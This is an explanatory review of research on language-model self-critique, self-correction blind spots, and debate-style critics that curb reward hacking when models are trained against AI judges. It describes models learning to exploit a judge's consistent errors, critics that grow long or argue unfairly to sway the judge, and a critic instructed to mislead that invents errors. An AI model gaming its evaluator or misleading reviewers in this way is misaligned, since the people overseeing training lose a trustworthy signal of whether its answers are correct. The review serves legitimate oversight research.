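Luo and colleagues illustrate their work with a self-critique that found an error the model was far from sure of. Google's PaLM 2 had to find the price of one razor when packs of four cost $4, the second pack was free and the customer had a $2 coupon. The model charged for both packs and answered 75 cents. In its critique, it correctly pointed out that one pack was free, which makes the price 25 cents. Over repeated attempts, the model had given the right answer 93% as often as its most common wrong one.

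### Errors attributed to someone else

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer or because it doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by putting the same error in two places. The model corrected a user's claim that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same claim appeared at the start of its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

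Let $a_{\text{own}}$ be the share of errors a model corrects when they appear in its own reply, and $a_{\text{user}}$ the share it corrects when they appear in the user's message. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}$$

A model that corrects 60% of errors in the user's message and 21% in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length before answering. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

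Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. Tsui traces the problem to training data. Ordinary training examples rarely contain words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", because people prefer polished answers to ones with mistakes and second thoughts. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

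Tsui also found that a model's internal activity differed depending on whether the same error appeared in its own reply or in a user's message. Shifting the activity of two small models towards the pattern for a user's message made them correct more of their own errors.

However, Tsui had inserted the errors in these tests, and many were simple. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models had the knowledge to fix at least that share. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, or because whatever misled them the first time misled them again. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't show how many of its real errors a model could correct by treating them as someone else's.

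*Verification Mirage* (2026) also suggests that the label on an error is only part of the problem. It had six models judge answers to questions about medical images. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each author's errors were, all six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable ones of its own.

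Separating the review from the writing helps in a limited way. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) found that a second review by the same model helped only in a fresh session.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have little or no blind spot on Tsui's tests. Some models can run with or without this working. The table compares how often three of them reached the right answer after an error appeared in their own reply.

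| Model | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, "Wait" added | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Adding the word "Wait" improved the models about as much as full reasoning did, which suggests that reasoning training mainly teaches models to look again. But every answer in the test contained an error, so a second look couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The models Huang and colleagues tested did make that mistake when they reviewed their answers, so the result doesn't show that developers should add "Wait" to everything.

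*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) classified reasoning models' rechecks of their earlier steps and found that about 85% to 95% only confirmed the step. Most of those steps may have been right, so this isn't the rate at which the models missed errors. But it does mean that a long passage of apparent self-checking is poor evidence that a model would have noticed a mistake.

Training can make the checks more useful. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to judge their own solutions. They became much more accurate at this and could also judge other models' solutions. They also got better at recovering when given partly corrupted reasoning to continue. The researchers had supplied those errors, as in Tsui's tests, so models may find their own errors harder to catch.

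### A formal limit on self-assessment

A model can't find some errors, however carefully it looks. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that an agent that conflates two things can't learn that they differ by perceiving each one separately. An agent can be a person, a model or a whole system.

A teacher who misreads every handwritten 8 as a 3 would mark a student's answer of 48 correct with complete confidence when the right answer is 43. Rereading it would not help, because she would see 43 again. Asking her whether she might have misread a digit would not help either, because she would respond the same way if the student had written 43.

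The proof takes two steps. Let $P(s)$ be what the agent perceives when it meets $s$. Anything the agent reports has to be computed from that perception, so the report can be written as $g(P(s))$, where $g$ is whatever the agent does with what it perceives. If the agent conflates $s_1$ and $s_2$, then

$$P(s_1) = P(s_2) \quad\text{and so}\quad g(P(s_1)) = g(P(s_2))$$

If a model can't distinguish an error in its work from a correct answer, its verdict, confidence rating and critique will be the same for both. More effort or a better prompt will help only if it enables the model to distinguish them.

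The result depends on the agent encountering the two things separately. If the teacher sees a 3 and an 8 side by side, the pair is a new input, and she may notice that the shapes differ. Mahran also assumes that the agent has no memory between cases and always responds the same way to the same input, but real models usually vary from run to run. In Song's earlier experiment, Claude's second review found errors that its first had missed, so Claude had overlooked those errors even though it was able to perceive them.

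A system that can run a test can also find errors it is sure of, because the test result is new input. The result has to differ between right and wrong answers in a way the system can perceive. If a teacher misreads a student's answer, a scanner that prints the answer wouldn't help, since she would misread the printout too, but a scanner that shows a red light for a wrong answer would. A model that can run the "/safedir" code gets a result as easy to read as the red light.

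The theorem doesn't apply to language models for most written work, even when they have no tools. Mahran counts copying as perception, so a model that can repeat its prompt word for word perceives the difference between any two prompts. Such a model can quote the faulty line of the "/safedir" code exactly. If it then approves the code, it has failed to work out what the line does, which is a kind of failure the theorem doesn't cover.

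The theorem matters more when the model lacks the information that would distinguish correct work from incorrect work. If a tax rate changes after a model's training ends, a program that uses the old rate becomes wrong, but the model receives the same text as if the rate had not changed. Without a current source, its critique must be the same in both cases.

### Slips and missing facts

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in chemistry. Four models drafted answers, wrote questions to test their own factual claims, answered those questions independently and then revised. When asked for a compound's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements, the models got 31.3% of values wrong without this checking and 29.5% wrong with it, which the researchers count as no improvement. Corrections based on an outside tool did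 reduce the errors, because the tool supplied a reference value that the models lacked.

Reviewing code without enough information has the same weakness. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) took programs that ten current models had written on mistaken assumptions, paired each with a correct program by the same model, and had all ten models review them. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. For every model, the rejection rate for wrong programs was at most 15 percentage points higher than the rate for correct ones. Most reviews were of other models' work, so the failure wasn't limited to self-critique.

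Self-critique is therefore most likely to catch lapses of attention, such as a miscalculated step, a requirement the model forgot or a test case it didn't try. It is least likely to catch errors that occur because the model has a fact wrong or doesn't know it. Tools can help it catch more errors, but a model that is sure of a fact may not look it up, so a developer would have to require the same tests and lookups for every answer.

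A model may be equally sure of a slip and a false fact, so its confidence doesn't show which of these errors it has made. A developer can use Tsui's method to tell them apart among errors already confirmed. The developer can show the model each error as a user's claim, then show it again with the relevant rule or data attached. If the model corrects the error without the attachment, a different prompt may be enough to catch others like it. If it corrects the error only with the attachment, it needed the information.

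## Does critique still help once a model is trained on the resulting judgments?

Critique can still help during training, at least in mathematics. In the fullest experiment so far, a model trained against a critic improved and kept its gains. When the same model was trained without a critic, it improved at first but then got worse, even as the judge gave it higher scores. The result depended on a word limit for the critic. Without the limit, the critic won almost every time and the model's accuracy collapsed.

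### Mistakes that training rewards

Random mistakes in the evaluator's judgments partly cancel out during training. But if the evaluator consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model earns a reward each time it gives one and learns to give more of them. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems, and the judge accepts 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. An honest attempt then earns an average reward of 0.65. If the judge accepts one particular kind of wrong answer 80% of the time, training will favour that kind. Among wrong answers, those the judge is confident are right earn the most reward, because it accepts them almost every time. A critic that lowers the acceptance rate from 80% to 40% makes honest attempts more rewarding again, provided it doesn't also lead the judge to reject right answers. But training then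 favours whatever wrong answers the critic still misses, so the critic has to catch kinds of error that were rare or absent when training began.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether critique still helps when a model is trained on the resulting judgments. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces the human raters. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the experiment a weaker system was judging a stronger one.

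| Format | What decides the reward |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | The judge reads the solution |
| Answer and critic | The judge reads the solution and a critique of it |
| Answer, critic and rebuttal | The judge also reads the solver's reply to the critique |
| Ground truth, for comparison | A program checks the final answer |

One model learned to play both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Except in the comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

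The post about the study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explains that users of the finished model would see only the solver's first answer. The critic is there to improve the training signal, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who wrote the post, don't mind if it argues unfairly as long as the answers improve.

### How the study measured the judge

Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which, like the macro-F1 score described earlier, doesn't reward a judge for accepting everything. It depends on all four kinds of verdict:

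$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The judge accepts $a$ right answers and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ right answers and $d$ wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Here is an invented case with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, before and after the model learns to exploit the judge.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
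|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.58 |
| After | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 0.96 | 77% | 0.24 |

The judge's performance declines as the reward rises. Its accuracy falls by only 8 points, but its MCC drops by more than half. The researchers treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

### Results over the course of training

When the judge saw only the answer, its MCC fell steadily. Accuracy on held-out problems rose and then declined, while the reward kept rising. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

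| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | 72.6% |
| Answer and critic | 74.7% |
| Ground truth | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. Steady accuracy probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer with no answer key sees only the reward, which doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't tell when to stop training.

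Late in the answer-only training, for example, the judge accepted a wrong answer to a counting problem. During the day, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the problem asks in how many orders the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. The model answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain, because it assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others, so the correct total is 704. The judge repeated the assumption when checking the solution and accepted the answer. A critic could have exposed the mistake with a single order that the count leaves out, such as letter 7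 followed by letter 9.

Critics in the study did sometimes make this kind of objection. In another problem, the model gave the minimum of an expression as about 15.86, when it is actually about 15.97. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the case the model relied on can't occur, and the judge rejected the answer.

The judge's consistent errors were also easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained the model on a fifth of the problems, its mathematical skill generalized less well to new problems, but its ability to convince the judge suffered less. They suggest this is because the judge makes similar errors on many questions, whereas each problem requires different mathematics.

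The comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that slower learning delayed the hacking. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers used a learning rate four times lower with the critic, and only half of each training batch went towards better solutions. The three answer-only runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show whether slower learning has this effect. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised peak accuracy, but concede that this is too high because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

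### A weaker judge leans on the critic

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The judge's MCC and the model's accuracy held up best with a critic and a rebuttal, less well with a critic alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, the model's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached under the stronger judge with a critic alone. Rebuttals hadn't helped the stronger judge in preliminary runs, because its performance already held up with a critic alone.

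The weakened judge seems to have relied on the critic instead of checking the mathematics. The researchers describe it as easily swayed, and many of the critic's objections were false. Once the solver could reply, the judge focused on the mathematics again. In one variant, the researchers told the critic to mislead the judge. The critic invented errors, the judge accepted them and its MCC fell, but the solver's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

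The ordinary critic wasn't a fair reviewer either. It was instructed to confirm right answers, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because its reward was higher whenever the judge voted against the solver. Such a critic would be a terrible source of labels, since its false alarm rate would be close to 100%, and whether the labels were still usable would depend on the judge.

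### Rising accuracy with a worsening judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answers improved while the judge's verdicts got worse. They trained a Qwen3 model on harder problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Accuracy on held-out problems rose more with a critic than without one, though less than with ground truth. But in the longer debates, the judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply after the first 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct answers. A stronger judge's verdicts deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly.

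This is possible because the training method compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and later only 20% and 5%. It now rejects most right answers, but they still score better on average than wrong ones, so training still favours them. A judge that is equally harsh on every answer mostly weakens the training signal. Being especially harsh on one kind of right answer is more dangerous. If the judge accepts right answers with short solutions only 3% of the time, they score worse than wrong answers and the model learns to avoid them.

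Wells and colleagues blame the format, in which the critic is rewarded only for rejections and has the last word. They used a single random seed and worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model already did well on these problems, so its reasoning had to be limited to leave room for improvement.

In earlier work with a narrower aim, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions. The debaters defended assigned answers, half of them wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether training against an opponent improves a model's own answers.

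In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover-estimator protocol, in which a critic states probabilities instead of locating a flaw. They report that the incentives failed even though the rewards followed the theory closely.

### Does the critic have to keep learning?

If answers adapt to the evaluator, a critic that never changes should eventually fall behind. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this in preliminary runs, where critics that didn't learn did no better than no critic at all. When they set solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other, the critic seemed to improve for about the first quarter of training and the solver for about the first 40%.

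Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found less need for a critic that learns. Instead of training a model, they generated up to 20 answers to each of 10 programming questions and kept the one the judge rated highest. Without a critic, this selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Selecting the best critiques as well brought small gains that could be due to chance.

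The results may differ because picking the best of 20 answers puts much less pressure on the judge than training does. Wells and colleagues point out that selection can only find answers the original model was reasonably likely to give, while training can gradually build up behaviour that the model almost never showed. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough for selection but not for training.

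Even a critic that can identify a wrong answer may not persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with access to the true labels. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones with reasonable accuracy when rewarded for that, but improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too hard to sway.

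### New errors that critics introduce

McAleese and colleagues showed that CriticGPT helped people find more bugs, and they assumed that better labels would produce a better model. But they also warned that a critic may remove some human biases from the labels and add its own, and that the critic's biases could make the trained model worse if they are consistent.

Raters who all read critiques from one model can all pick up the same mistake, whereas raters working alone make many different ones. Suppose raters alone mislabel 10% of programs, roughly at random, and a critic's help reduces this to 5%. Suppose also that its critiques falsely claim a new library function doesn't exist, which persuades raters to reject 80% of correct programs that use it. If those programs make up 2% of the data, the wrong rejections account for only 1.6 percentage points of the 5% error rate. The labels contain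 half as many errors as before, but a model trained on them still learns never to use the function.

In the DeepMind study, a critic damaged training in preliminary runs that had no word limit. The critic's comments grew much longer, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but may stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. The researchers think that critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

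### Would a varied jury help?

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose replacing the single judge with a jury. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues partly test the idea in their own experiments with groups of judges.

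The argument rests on majority voting. If nine jurors each accept 20% of bad answers, and their errors are unrelated, the majority accepts only about 2%. A model that could give 100 kinds of wrong answer would find about 20 that fool a given juror but only about two that fool the jury.

For this to work, each juror has to be right more often than wrong, and jurors must not make the same errors. Both conditions also have to hold for the answers the model learns to give, which may differ greatly from the average answer. In the example, training could still lead the model to find the two kinds of answer that fool the majority and give them repeatedly. Carro and colleagues note that their debates, which used fixed positions, test only the average case.

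AI jurors' errors are usually far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by small Qwen3 judges, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. By the formula for effective votes given earlier, nine jurors with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.05 independent ones. Juries that mixed models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Choosing jurors with different errors would require knowing which cases each gets wrong, and developers don't know that in advance.

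In the DeepMind experiment, the judge voted eight times on every answer. This reduced random variation, but the model trained without a critic still learned to exploit the errors the votes had in common.

People can share biases too. In Liu and colleagues' debates, judges who had heard one side use an argument designed to exploit a bias wrote 196 explanations of their verdicts, and in 121 of those cases (62%) they had chosen that side. No type of reasoning they gave protected them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes systematic human error as a weak point of debate and discusses protocol changes that might partly reduce it.

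Confident errors are a particular problem for juries that give more weight to confident members. UK AISI, the same institute, lists as an open question whether developers should weight training signals by raters' confidence. A common rule gives a juror with confidence $p$ a weight of

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose votes are weighted by the log-odds of each juror's confidence, and one juror is 95% sure of the wrong verdict while two are each 60% sure of the right one. The confident juror's weight is 2.94 and the other two jurors' weights add up to 0.81, so the wrong verdict wins, although a simple majority vote would have been right. Weighting helped Carro and colleagues' human groups, but a model in training would be rewarded most for answers that make jurors confidently wrong. None of these studies trained a model against a varied jury.

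### The experiment that would settle it

McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would be to train the same model twice, once on labels from people working alone and once on labels from people with critiques, and compare the finished models. They thought this too expensive to run.

Programming would suit this experiment because researchers could score both models with hidden tests that neither the raters nor the critic had seen. They should train both from the same starting model, with the same learning rate and the same labelling budget, since critiques take time to read. A third model trained directly on the hidden tests would show how much improvement was possible. Researchers would need to train each model several times and measure accuracy throughout training, because a single measurement at the end could miss a peak and decline like the one in the DeepMind study.

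Raters should also record a verdict and a confidence level before they see the critique. The researchers could then check whether the model trained without critiques learns the errors that raters made confidently, and whether critiques prevent this. If critiques made the labels more accurate but not the model, that would suggest the critic had introduced consistent errors of its own. Comparing the kinds of mistakes the models make would help identify those errors.

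Kenton and colleagues have come closest to this experiment, but they used an AI judge from the same family as the model it judged, and no human raters. They tested only mathematics, where every answer is right or wrong. No hidden test exists for research or writing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest scoring such work with a more powerful AI judge that takes no part in training. Errors that this judge shared with the training judge would not show up in the scores.
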